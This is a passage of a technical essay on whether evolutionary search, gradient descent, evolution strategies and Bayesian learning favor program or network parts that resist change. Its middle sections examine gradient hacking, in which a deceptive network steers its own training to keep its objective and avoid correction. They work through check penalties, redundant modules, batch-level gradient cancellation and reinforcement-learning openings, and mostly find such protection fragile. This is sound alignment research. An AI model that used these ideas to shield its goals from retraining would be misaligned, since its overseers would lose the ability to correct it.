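More search does not always produce longer programs. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), increasing the number of language model calls from 45 to 200 raised the success rate from 40% to 70% and shortened the code from 80 lines to 59.

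*Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that program growth also depends partly on what the model is told to do. The paper compared six versions of LLaMEA, a system that evolves optimization algorithms. When every edit came with an instruction to refine and simplify, program length stayed fairly level or fell. The version with the best scores, which alternated between simplifying and writing something new, also avoided bloat. In other versions, programs often grew without a matching gain in score. The ranking is uncertain because each version had only five runs.

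### Whether protection explains this growth

In standard genetic programming, crossover leaves average program size unchanged, so growth has to come from selection. A language model can add more code than it removes, so programs can grow even if longer ones have no advantage.

van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, provide some evidence that this happens. By default, LLaMEA keeps one program and replaces it only when an edit produces a better one. Failed edits don't cost the program its place, so protection from them gives it no advantage. Program length still rose consistently during the runs. Some of the growth was probably useful, because more complex programs tended to score better on two of the three tasks. But complexity also rose on the third task, finding short routes through a set of cities, where simpler programs tended to score better. Selection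 for higher scores probably didn't cause that growth.

Many of these systems keep good parents in an archive, which makes protection less valuable in the same way. In Soule and Foster's genetic programming experiment, programs grew very little when a parent replaced any offspring that was not strictly better.

A language model can also find and remove dead code. *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design* (2026) warns that repeated edits can cause bloat and adds a cleanup step, in which the model merges duplicated branches and deletes dead or redundant logic. The system accepts the shorter program only if its performance stays nearly the same. This step targets code that would have protected a program from crossover.

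Dead code could still protect a program if the model mistook it for working code and edited it instead of the code that runs. None of these studies measured how often that happens. The best models available in late 2026 should make this mistake less often than the weaker models used in these studies.

### What effective fitness assumes

Padding raises a program's effective fitness only if each program receives a limited number of changes, the changes are blind, and a program leaves fewer descendants when changes damage its offspring.

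| Condition | Crossover on trees | Edits by a language model | Gradient steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited number of changes | Yes, one branch per offspring | Varies from one line to a full rewrite | No, every parameter with a nonzero slope moves |
| Blind changes | Yes | No | No |
| Parent pays for damaged offspring | Yes | Often not, if the system keeps the parent | No, there are no offspring |

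SGD resembles Stevenson's second mutation rule, under which each instruction had its own chance of mutating and padding no longer helped. Suppose a network has 20 working parameters and 5 unused ones, whose slopes are zero. Adding 175 more unused parameters doesn't change the slopes of the working ones, so they move as far as before. In the earlier GP example, by contrast, the same padding cut the share of spoiled offspring from 57.6% to 7.2%.

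Two common additions to SGD could in principle change this. The first is gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update. It usually computes the gradient's overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. If this exceeds a limit, it shrinks all the slopes by the same factor.

Suppose the clipping limit is 5 and the working parameters have slopes of 3 and 4, which gives an overall size of 5. Adding a thousand unused parameters with zero slopes leaves the size at 5, so they don't reduce the update. But if another active part of the network has slopes with an overall size of 12, the total is √(25 + 144) = 13, and clipping shrinks every slope to 5/13, or 38%, of its value. Clipping can therefore slow changes to one part of the network when another active part has large slopes, but training keeps changing that other part too.

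The second addition is adaptive step sizes. Adam, a widely used method, keeps a running average of each parameter's slopes and divides it by the typical size of that parameter's recent slopes. A parameter whose slope is always 0.001 then moves about as fast as one whose slope is always 1. A small slope therefore protects a parameter less under Adam, unless the slope is exactly zero or keeps changing sign. The calculation uses only the parameter's own history, so unused parameters elsewhere don't affect it.

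Padding a program with unused parameters should not protect the others from gradient steps, because training does not have a fixed amount of change to spread evenly over all parameters. Clipping limits the total change but divides it in proportion to the gradients, so unused parameters get none of it. This is an inference from the update rules, not an experimental result.

Extra parameters that contribute to a network's output don't protect its behavior from change. Suppose a prediction is the sum of its weights and needs to rise by 1. A single weight would have to rise by 1, whereas 100 equal weights would each rise by 0.01. Each weight changes less, but the prediction changes by the same amount.

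The second condition fails because a small enough gradient step lowers the loss on the current batch. Exposing working code to changes is a disadvantage in GP because most of them do harm, whereas gradient descent usually improves the network by changing working parameters.

A gradient step can still raise the loss on data outside its batch. In the earlier example of a model that predicts a·x + b, the step on the second batch lowers b slightly, which raises the loss on the first example from 12.96 to 13.12. Fine-tuning can similarly damage old abilities that the new data doesn't test. Such harm could lead training to favor robust solutions, but it would not make padding useful.

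The third condition fails because no undamaged rival replaces a network after a harmful step. Training continues from the changed network, and later steps can repair the damage. Developers sometimes train several networks and keep the best, which reintroduces a form of selection. That selection might favor networks that withstand training well, but unused parameters would still not reduce the updates to the working ones.

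### Hubinger's proposal

In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) considers a network that pursues its own objective, behaves well during training to avoid correction, and understands how training works. Such a network might act to steer how gradient descent updates it.

Hubinger's main example is a network that checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has. Gradient descent computes the slope for each parameter as if all the others stayed fixed. If changing the objective alone would trigger the failure, the slope should point against changing it. Hubinger grants that gradient descent would probably remove the check if the network were actually failing because of it, but argues that the check can prevent that failure from ever happening.

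A small calculation shows how far this can work. Let g be a parameter that encodes the objective, with a current value of 1, and suppose that the ordinary training loss falls as g falls. The check adds a penalty of strength K when g moves away from 1:

loss = g + K × (g − 1)²

With K = 50, the slope for g is 1 + 100 × (g − 1), which is zero at g = 0.99. So g moves slightly and stops there, which means the check has protected the objective.

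But K is also a parameter, and the slope of the loss with respect to K is (g − 1)², or 0.0001. Because this slope is positive, gradient descent lowers K, which lets g move further and makes K fall faster. With a learning rate of 0.01, removing the check takes about 17 million steps. Adam compensates for the tiny slope and would remove the check in roughly 5,000 steps.

The calculation shows a problem with the idea that the network never reaches the point of failure. The check matters only if something pulls on the objective. That pull shifts the objective a little, which makes the penalty slightly positive, and gradient descent starts to weaken the check. The protection can last a long time, but in this example it is temporary.

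The penalty also has to increase smoothly. If the network works normally until g falls below 0.9 and then fails completely, the slope at g = 0.95 is unaffected by that failure, so gradient descent keeps lowering g past 0.9. In GP, an offspring with g below 0.9 would fail, but its unchanged relatives would survive.

A check like this never lowers the training loss, so ordinary training does not favor it. The proposal depends on a network that already has the goal of preserving its objective and can plan how to do so. If such a check appeared, it would exist because it reduces change, but it would come from the network's planning rather than from selection among many networks.

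Hubinger was particularly concerned about developers who inspect a network only once, at the end of training. A deceptive network might steer its updates so that it behaves the same way but no longer does the reasoning that the inspection would detect. The proposed remedy is to inspect networks throughout training.

### Millidge's argument

Millidge makes the case against gradient hacking in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), published by an AI safety company. The argument concerns networks that learn from a fixed set of data, and it rests on five properties of gradient descent:

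- It updates every parameter at once, according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. This includes the parameters of the part doing the hacking, as well as its inputs and outputs.
- Each step goes in the steepest downhill direction, so a part that raises the loss cannot make up for it by lowering the loss elsewhere.
- It has no memory of past performance, so having lowered the loss earlier earns a part no protection now.
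- It uses only the slopes and ignores how changes to different parameters interact. A trap that depends on such interactions does not deter it.
- It responds only to the slope at the current point, so a large rise in loss a short distance away does not deter it either.

If one part of a network makes another part produce wrong outputs, gradient descent will, in a single step, weaken the first part, change its inputs, cut its connections to the second part and make the second part less sensitive to it.

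Millidge contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, the broader family of methods that includes GP. Genetic algorithms accept any change that leaves the whole good enough, so a harmful part can survive if the rest makes up for it. Gradient descent changes the harmful part directly. Millidge expects that gradient hackers would probably show up much more clearly if people trained networks with genetic algorithms.

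The contrast is sound, but Millidge goes too far in arguing that no part of a network can shield itself from updates as long as its effect on the loss is differentiable, meaning that the loss has a well-defined slope. The earlier model a·b·x is a counterexample, since its loss is smooth but training gets stuck when a and b are both zero.

A gradient hacker could try to use the same effect through redundancy. Suppose two parts of a network can each ruin its answers, with strengths p and q between 0 and 1, and

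loss = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

When p and q are both 1, weakening only one of them doesn't lower the loss, because the other still makes the answer wrong. Both slopes are therefore zero, so gradient descent changes neither part, even though removing both would bring the loss to zero.

But this protection is fragile. If p and q each start one millionth below 1, their slopes are tiny but positive. With a learning rate of 0.01, the gap below 1 grows by 1% per step, and gradient descent removes both parts after about 1,400 steps. To survive, the two parts would have to stay at exactly full strength or cause failures so rarely that training could seldom correct them.

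The evidence on either side is mostly reasoning of this kind. Millidge tried to build small gradient hackers by hand and failed, but acknowledges that a lack of ingenuity could be the reason. The argument suggests that long-lasting protection is difficult under ordinary training, but doesn't show that protection is impossible.

### A test with two identical modules

Another proposed defense shows the difference between random and directed changes especially clearly. A network contains two identical copies of a module and a part that compares them. The network passes on their shared output if the copies agree and fails if they disagree.

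The defense works against random mutation in the sense that nearly all surviving descendants have the original module. A mutation almost always changes one copy and not the other, which makes the offspring fail.

But this design lowers a program's effective fitness. For example, a program with 20 working units out of 200 loses 7.2% of its offspring to crossover. Duplicating the working part gives 40 working units out of 220, and every change to either copy is now fatal. With crossover applied to 90% of copies, the program loses 0.9 × 40/220, or about 16%, of its offspring. An equally fit program without the duplicate would displace it. The defense keeps the module unchanged among the survivors, but selection does not favor programs with the defense. This weakens the expectation that genetic algorithms would readily produce gradient hackers, at least ones of this kind.

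Gradient descent can change the modules without breaking the defense. Let each module be a single number, m₁ and m₂, and let the output be their average as long as they agree. Both start at 1, and the correct output is 2. The squared error has a slope of −1 for each module, so with a learning rate of 0.1, both rise to 1.1 and still agree. A single module without the defense would have risen to 1.2, so the defense halves the speed of the change but does not prevent it.

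This result does not depend on averaging. Let f(m₁, m₂) be any smooth rule that returns m when both modules equal m, and let f₁ and f₂ be its slopes with respect to the two modules. Raising both modules by a small amount must raise the output by the same amount, so

f₁ + f₂ = 1

Gradient descent initially changes the output f₁² + f₂² times as fast as it would with a single module. Since f₁ and f₂ add up to 1, this factor is at least one half. So no smooth comparison of this kind can stop the module from changing while the copies agree.

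The defense could still work because real steps have a finite size. Rounding errors or small internal differences can make the copies disagree slightly. If disagreement adds a penalty of K × (m₁ − m₂)², each step multiplies the disagreement by 1 − 4λK, where λ is the learning rate. With λ = 0.1 and K = 100, the multiplier is −39, so even a tiny difference grows 39-fold with each step. Keeping training stable would require λ below 0.005, which would make the module change at least 20 times more slowly.

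A very strict comparison can therefore slow training by making it unstable. But a network would have difficulty maintaining one, because the copies would need to agree almost perfectly from the start, gradient descent would tend to weaken the comparison whenever they disagreed, and the lower learning rate would also slow useful learning throughout the network.

### The comparison with selfish genes

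Biology has many examples of parts that spread at the expense of the whole. Normally, each of an animal's two copies of a gene has an even chance of passing to an offspring. Some genes are passed on more often than that, which biologists call meiotic drive. In mice, a group of linked genes called the t haplotype does this by disabling sperm that lack it.

Suppose a gene of this kind reaches 90% of a male's offspring instead of 50%, but reduces his number of offspring by 20%. It passes on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 copies for every offspring the male would otherwise have had, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary gene. The gene spreads even though it harms the animals that carry it.

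Genetic programming allows something similar, since Altenberg's conservative blocks of code can spread without improving a program. The t haplotype also illustrates Altenberg's objection to protection by dead code. The haplotype depends on several genes staying together, and a rearrangement of the chromosome keeps recombination from separating them. Dead code usually has nothing to keep it with the code it protects.

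The comparison with gradient descent is weaker. Parts of a network don't compete to leave more copies of themselves, so a part cannot spread by getting more than its share. But nothing like recombination regularly separates the parts of a network, so parts that support each other can stay together throughout training. The comparison therefore makes it easier to imagine how two parts could protect each other, but it doesn't identify a process that would favor parts that do.

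Language-model search may be closer to the biological case. If a model habitually adds a certain piece of code, the code can spread through many programs without improving their scores. Pelleriti and colleagues found repeated lines, some of which may have spread this way, but they did not test this.

### Where ordinary training leaves openings

Millidge also lists ways real training falls short of ideal gradient descent. Some training setups limit each slope separately instead of the overall size of the gradient. If the limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a weight of 1,000 needs at least a million steps to reach zero, while a weight of 1 could reach it in a thousand. Very large weights could therefore last longer, although a much smaller change might disable the part they belong to.

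A part of the network might also avoid modification by raising the loss on some examples and lowering it on others, so that its gradients cancel when averaged over a batch. Millidge considers this the hardest case to detect. Cancellation is also normal at the end of successful training, when different examples pull a parameter equally in opposite directions, so it would not by itself indicate gradient hacking. But because batches are random, the gradients would rarely cancel exactly in every batch.

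Gradient descent also makes slow progress where the loss is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With the check on g, for example, the loss rises steeply when g moves but hardly changes with K. Millidge expects better optimization methods to remove this kind of protection, as Adam does in that calculation. Some networks also contain operations that block gradients. Developers know where these are, and they can also monitor clipping and measure how steep the loss is in different directions.

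The largest exception to Millidge's argument is reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions, so its outputs affect the data that later updates use. Even if the update rule had no flaws, a network could influence its training through its choice of outputs, without shielding any of its parameters from the gradient.

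## Why noisy training favors solutions insensitive to small changes

Millidge's argument relies partly on the fact that gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so a steep rise in the loss a short distance away doesn't affect the update. But if noise keeps nudging the parameters during training, the updates also depend on the loss at nearby points. Training can then favor solutions that tolerate nudges, even without a population of competing networks. This is easiest to see in a method that adds noise on purpose.

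### Evolution strategies

The form of evolution strategy that researchers now use for neural networks keeps a single list of parameters, θ. In each round it makes N copies of the network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and measures each copy's reward. It then discards the copies and moves θ toward the noise that gave high rewards and away from the noise that gave low ones. If adding 0.1 to a parameter gives a reward of 5 and subtracting 0.1 gives 3, the update raises the parameter.

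The changes are blind, as in GP, but no altered copy survives. Their results only determine the direction of one small step.

Let f(θ) be the reward, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and ε a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the update climbs the slope of

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

This is the average reward of the noisy copies, which can differ from the reward of θ itself. For small σ,

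J(θ) ≈ f(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. Its trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, which give the curvature of f along each parameter. The effects of the slopes of f cancel in the average because the noise is equally likely to go either way. The effect of curvature does not cancel, because near a peak the reward falls in both directions. The trace is therefore negative there and acts as a penalty.

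Suppose training could bring a one-parameter network to either of two peaks. One has height 10 and curvature −400, and the other has height 9 and curvature −20.

| Noise (σ) | Average reward on the sharp peak | Average reward on the flat peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 9.92 | 9.00 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 8.90 |

The sharp peak is better until the noise σ exceeds about 0.073, after which the flat one is better. This is the same trade-off as in survival of the flattest, except that here the penalty is part of the objective.

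The penalty adds up over parameters, so a million parameters with a curvature of −0.0004 each add the same penalty as one with a curvature of −400. Adding unused parameters does not reduce the penalty, because each adds zero to the trace. The only way to lower it is to make the working parameters less sensitive.

The push toward flatness also requires curvature to vary. If f had the same curvature everywhere, the penalty would be constant, and J and f would have identical slopes.

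Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that the usual version of ES keeps the noise level σ fixed. If the method could adjust σ, it could raise the average reward on a sharp peak by reducing σ instead of leaving the peak. Selection for lower mutation rates has the same effect in evolving populations.

Maximizing average reward also differs slightly from seeking robustness. One of Lehman and colleagues' two-parameter test landscapes was a hill with a small hole of zero reward at the top. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy placed θ in the middle of the hole, because most of the noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as did ordinary gradient ascent.

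### Robustness in a simulated walking robot

Lehman and colleagues also tested larger networks, with about 167,000 parameters, that made a simulated humanoid robot walk. They compared an evolution strategy with two other methods: a genetic algorithm that used random mutation, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients and adds no noise to the parameters. They took ten networks trained by each method, all with a reward of about 6,000.

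Each network's score was the median reward of 1,000 noisy copies divided by the original's reward. A score of 0.5 means the median copy earned half the original's reward. The noise had σ = 0.02, the same value the evolution strategy used in training.

The evolution strategy's networks were the most robust, as expected from the formula for J. More surprisingly, TRPO's networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks received only the weaker noise they had evolved with. Selection among randomly altered networks therefore did not guarantee more robustness than following gradients.

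The genetic algorithm's weaker noise may explain its poor result. The algorithm used mutations with σ = 0.00224 because larger ones made evolution unstable. Since the curvature penalty grows with σ², it was about 80 times weaker than in the evolution strategy. But the methods also differed in how they chose updates and how long they trained, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Training the walking networks with several values of σ would have tested this more directly, but Lehman and colleagues varied σ only in the two-parameter landscapes.

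### Evolution strategies on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They needed only 30 noisy copies per round, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. They suggested that the resulting models should be more robust to noise and harder to compromise through later fine-tuning, but cited other work for this and did not measure it.

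Qiu and colleagues did report one result that fits a preference for broad peaks. They rewarded models for short answers. Models trained with GRPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method, sometimes learned to output short strings of nonsense when the penalty for departing from the original model was weak or absent. Models trained with the evolution strategy did not, even though they had no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues argue that a solution that exploits the reward seldom has other high-scoring solutions all around it. But the two methods also explore differently, so this is only indirect evidence about flatness.

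In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity to noise directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. At several stages, they made 300 noisy copies of the model at each of several noise levels. Before fine-tuning, noise hardly changed the average reward. After 100 rounds it clearly lowered the reward, and after 500 rounds it did so more consistently.

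The models therefore became more sensitive to noise as training went on. This is consistent with the formula, because J can rise along with sensitivity. If the parent's reward goes from 0.3 to 0.8 and the loss due to noise goes from 0 to 0.1, the average reward of the copies still increases from 0.3 to 0.7. A trained model also has more reward to lose. Testing whether evolution strategies produce flatter solutions than gradient training would require comparing models from both methods that have the same reward, which Dailey and colleagues' main experiments do not do.

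For much of the training, every noisy copy did worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. The copies were all worse because the noise acted in so many dimensions. Suppose a peak has the same curvature in 10,000 directions. A noisy copy moves a little in all of them, so the losses add up to nearly the same total every time. If curvature is the only source of variation, the copies' rewards average about 71 standard deviations below the parent's.

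All the copies lose about the same amount to curvature, so the differences between them can still show which directions are better. Averaging then cancels much of the useless movement. With Dailey and colleagues' settings, the averaged step loses about 1/120 as much to curvature as a single noisy copy does.

In an evolution strategy, frequent damage to offspring does not by itself put a parent at a disadvantage, because the update depends on how the average reward changes as θ moves. In GP, by contrast, a parent with only damaged offspring would soon die out.

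Much of the models' tolerance of noise probably predates fine-tuning. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Both raised the model's accuracy on Countdown from about 20% to about 75%, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters a distance of 87 (the square root of the sum of squared changes), while GRPO moved them 1.

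Nearly all the extra movement was a random walk. If the reward gave no direction at all, the expected squared distance after T rounds would be

α² × T × d / N

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The model could thus wander a long way in random directions and still solve the task.

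Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets* (2026) attributes the broad region of low loss around a pretrained model to pretraining and to the large number of parameters. If that is right, gradient training produced most of this flatness before any evolution strategy was involved.

### How SGD penalizes sharpness

SGD's finite step size and random batches can both steer it away from sharp solutions, even without deliberately added noise. Here η is the learning rate, written λ in earlier formulas, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so its trace is positive in a valley.

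In a valley with loss c·x²/2, where x is the displacement from the bottom and c is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, |x| grows with every step. With η = 0.01, training therefore cannot settle in a valley whose curvature is above 200.

Below that limit, the effect is gentler. A long series of tiny steps, adding up to the same η, would multiply x by e^(−ηc). One full step takes x slightly further down, as if the curvature were about c × (1 + ηc/2). Barrett and Dherin (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derive the general version. Gradient descent approximately follows the path that tiny steps would take on the modified loss

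L + (η/4) × ‖∇L‖²

where ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. At equal loss, this penalty is larger in a sharper valley. With η = 0.001 and a loss of 0.1, for example, it is 0.02 when the curvature is 400 and 0.001 when the curvature is 20.

At the bottom of any valley, all the slopes are zero, so the penalty disappears. Step size can therefore influence which valley training reaches, but it cannot move a network along the bottom to a flatter place the way noise can.

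Blanc and colleagues (2020) showed this for SGD with random errors added to the training answers at every step. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) extended the result in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. For small learning rates, such training behaves approximately as if the loss were

L + (ηs²/4B) × trace(H)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors, B is the batch size, and L is half the squared error.

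A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. It predicts a·b, and the correct answer is 1, so every pair with a·b = 1 fits equally well. The trace of H at such a pair is a² + b², which is 4.25 at a = 2, b = 0.5 and 2 at a = b = 1.

Let r be the prediction minus the training answer. The slopes are r·b for a and r·a for b, so one step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. Squaring both and subtracting gives

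new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

The step brings a² and b² closer together whether r is positive or negative. If the training answer is always 1, r is zero once a·b = 1, and a model that reaches a = 2, b = 0.5 stays there. If the answer is randomly 0.5 or 1.5, r stays near ±0.5. With η = 0.02, the difference between a² and b² halves about every 7,000 steps, and the model drifts toward a = b = 1, the flattest solution. In this example, the noise penalizes the trace as strongly as an evolution strategy with σ = 0.05 would.

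Removing the noise stops the drift, so the noise causes the flatness here. Ordinary batches can supply the same noise. For example, if the training set contains the same input with the answers 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, SGD with one example per batch makes the same updates. But if a network fits every example exactly, all the slopes become zero and the noise no longer pushes the network toward flatness. Batch noise can also cause stochastic collapse, in which it drives parameters into regions they cannot leave.

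### Flatness depends on how the parameters are written

The pair a = 10, b = 0.1 gives the same predictions as a = b = 1, but its trace is 100 instead of 2. Similarly, in many neural networks one can multiply the weights leading into a unit by 10 and divide the weights leading out of it by 10 without changing any output. Larger factors can make the network as sharp as one likes. Dinh and colleagues (2017) used such rescalings in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* to argue against explaining good performance on new data by flatness.

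The objection is weaker when the question is whether a solution withstands change, because noise acts on the actual parameters and affects the two versions differently. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each parameter shifts the prediction by about 0.014 at a = b = 1 and by about 0.1 at a = 10, b = 0.1.

If the noise is instead 1% of each parameter's size, both predictions shift by about 1.4%. So flatness protects against a particular kind of change, just as the protection dead code gives depends on the operator. A comparison of flatness between two networks means little unless it specifies the scale of the noise.

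### The learning coefficient

Bayesian learning gives another reason why insensitive solutions might be common. It assigns a probability to every possible set of parameters, rather than picking one, based on how well the set fits the data and how likely it seemed beforehand. The probability of a region of parameter space depends on how good its best solution is and how many nearly equally good solutions surround it.

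Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this precise. For a large number of examples n, each region has a free energy of about

n × L + λ × log n

L is the average loss per example at the region's best point, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. A region's probability is proportional to e^(−free energy), so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

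The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the set of good solutions shrinks as the allowed loss gets closer to the minimum. The volume of parameters whose loss is within δ of the minimum is roughly proportional to δ^λ. With one parameter x and loss x², λ is 1/2, so making δ 10,000 times smaller makes the region 100 times narrower. With loss x⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change makes the region only 10 times narrower. A parameter that never affects the loss adds nothing to λ.

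With n examples, only solutions whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep a substantial share of the probability. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives the term λ × log n.

Suppose a precise solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and a tolerant one has L = 0.11 and λ = 5.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of precise solution | Free energy of tolerant solution |
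| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 238.2 | 144.5 |
| 20,000 | 2,198.1 | 2,249.5 |

With 1,000 examples, the tolerant solution is far more probable than the precise one, although it fits slightly worse. The precise solution becomes more probable above about 14,400 examples, because the term for fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the other term grows only with the logarithm of that number.

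The learning coefficient also avoids the rescaling problem, because smoothly rewriting the parameters does not change it. It is 1/2 at both a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1, so it cannot distinguish these two solutions, although noise affects them very differently.

### Programs in which errors do not matter

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) applies this theory to programs in the form of Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. To make the space of programs continuous, Murfet and Troiani give each table entry some probability of being misread every time the machine consults it. An ordinary program is a point where all these probabilities are zero.

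Murfet and Troiani's main example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table has six rules, one for each combination of a symbol (A, B or blank) and a state (accept or reject). There are 30 ways to misread an entry. They ran the machine for two steps on all six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30 ways, a single misreading never changed the answer.

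Some misreadings are harmless because the machine never uses the misread rule. On these inputs, for instance, it never reads a blank while in the accept state. Others affect something that no longer matters. Once the machine has found an A and accepted, it can write the wrong symbol over the A and still give the right answer.

Two such errors can together make the machine reject the string, as when it writes B over the A and then misreads the rule for a B in the accept state.

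Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. If d kinds of misreading are possible and the program always gives the right answer despite up to C misreadings, then

λ ≤ d / (2 × (C + 1))

For the 24 harmless kinds of error, C is 1, so λ is at most 6, compared with 12 for a program that tolerates no errors. At n = 1,000, the lower limit reduces the largest possible penalty from about 83 to 41. The bound applies when only these 24 kinds can occur. It cannot show a benefit for all possible errors at once, because a program cannot correct a misreading in the step that sets its final answer.

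Other things being equal, Bayesian learning favors programs in which errors matter less, because these programs have more working variants around them and the variants' probabilities add up. This is closer to Langdon and Poli's explanation of bloat, in which long programs become common because more of them work. It differs from the protection hypothesis, since nothing alters the programs here and they have no offspring to lose.

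Adding error correction to a program does not always help, because the correction needs its own rules, which the machine can also misread. Similarly, duplicating a module in GP gives crossover more working code to disrupt. Murfet and Troiani also stress that the results depend on how the simulating machine reads and executes the table, so a different design could make different errors harmless.

### From Bayesian learning to SGD

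These results do not transfer directly to SGD. Bayesian learning weighs every region of the parameter space at once, whereas SGD follows one path from one starting point. SGD may never reach the most probable region, or it may stop in one that has little probability but is easy to reach.

In the a·b model, Bayesian learning favors flatter solutions only mildly. If it starts with equal probability for all values of a and b in some range, a short stretch of the line a·b = 1 near a = b = 1 gets about 1.5 times the probability of an equally long stretch near a = 2, b = 0.5, because the band of good solutions around the line is wider where the loss is flatter. SGD with random errors in the answers moves all the way toward a = b, while SGD with correct answers does not move toward flatter solutions once it has reached the line.

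Some methods bring SGD closer to Bayesian learning by adding carefully scaled noise to every step, so that over a very long run the parameters visit each region roughly in proportion to its probability. Ordinary training doesn't do this. Murfet and Troiani also warn that, even for Bayesian learning, the terms the formula leaves out may be important for programs. A low learning coefficient is therefore a reason to think SGD might find a solution, but it isn't enough to predict that it will.

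### Flat on the old loss, movable on a new one

These mechanisms favor solutions where the current training loss is flat. Fine-tuning on a new objective follows the gradient of the new loss, which does not depend on the curvature of the old one.

Suppose a parameter x is at 0, the minimum of the old loss, and the new loss is (x − 1)². The slope of the new loss there is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves x to 0.2 regardless of the old loss's curvature. The old loss then rises by 8 if its curvature is 400 and by 0.4 if it is 20. A flatter minimum reduces the damage to the old performance but not the change to the parameter. If the new training is meant to remove the old behavior, the updates continue until that behavior is gone.

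Flatness can slow such a change somewhat. If the correct answer in the a·b model changes from 1 to 0, the first step lowers the prediction by about η × (a² + b²). With η = 0.02, the drop is 0.04 at the flatter solution, a = b = 1, and 0.085 at a = 2, b = 0.5. The flatter solution initially changes about half as fast, but doubling the learning rate makes up for this. On inputs that the old training data did not cover, the old loss may not indicate how fast the outputs will change.

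In large networks, tolerance of random changes is especially weak evidence of tolerance of directed ones. A random move of length 87 in 4 billion dimensions typically goes only about 0.0014 in any direction chosen beforehand. This helps explain how Hoy and colleagues' model could drift so far at random and still work, even though a directed change of length 1 raised its Countdown accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

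Directions that are flat for one task may not be flat for another. When Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn with the evolution strategy, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, it rose to 78.3%. The evolution strategy did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions, so the damage was not general.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found a similar loss in a smaller model. Its Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 rounds, but its performance on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, kept falling, eventually by about 10%. They blamed the large parameter changes. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, disagree. They found that, under suitable settings, abilities outside the training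 task mostly survived large parameter changes, and they think the earlier models had overfitted their small training sets. This is plausible, because Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used only 200 examples per task.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that solutions from evolution strategies better survive later fine-tuning, but this remains untested. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of tasks, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% during three further rounds of training with the evolution strategy, but stayed at about 70% with GRPO. The suggestion would lead us to expect the opposite, but each model continued with the method that had trained it, and the evolution strategy changes parameters far more. A fair test would train two copies of a model to the same accuracy, one with each method, and then fine-tune both on the same new objective with the same gradient updates.

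## Parts of a network that gradient updates do not reach

A flat solution still changes if a new loss has a nonzero gradient there. But some parameters never change because their gradient is zero on every training example, and others barely change because their gradients are tiny. Both cases arise in ordinary training, without a gradient hacker or a module that developers built to block gradients.

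### Inactive units, saturated units and vanishing gradients

A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Units in the next layer multiply the result by their own weights.

ReLU, a widely used activation function, leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a unit computes x − 5 before the ReLU, and every x in the training data lies between 0 and 3, so the unit outputs 0 on all of the data. A small change to its incoming weight or bias leaves the output at 0, so the gradient for both is zero. The gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output, so it is also zero. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls such a unit dead if it becomes inactive on the whole training set and stays that way.

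Inactive units can recover. Changes in earlier layers may make the sum positive, and in the example, a new training input of x = 8 would activate the unit immediately. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that inactive ReLU units are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training. It can be hard to tell whether a unit is dead. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that in some layers of a language model with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and diverse set of texts. Those neurons might still respond to patterns too rare to appear in the texts.

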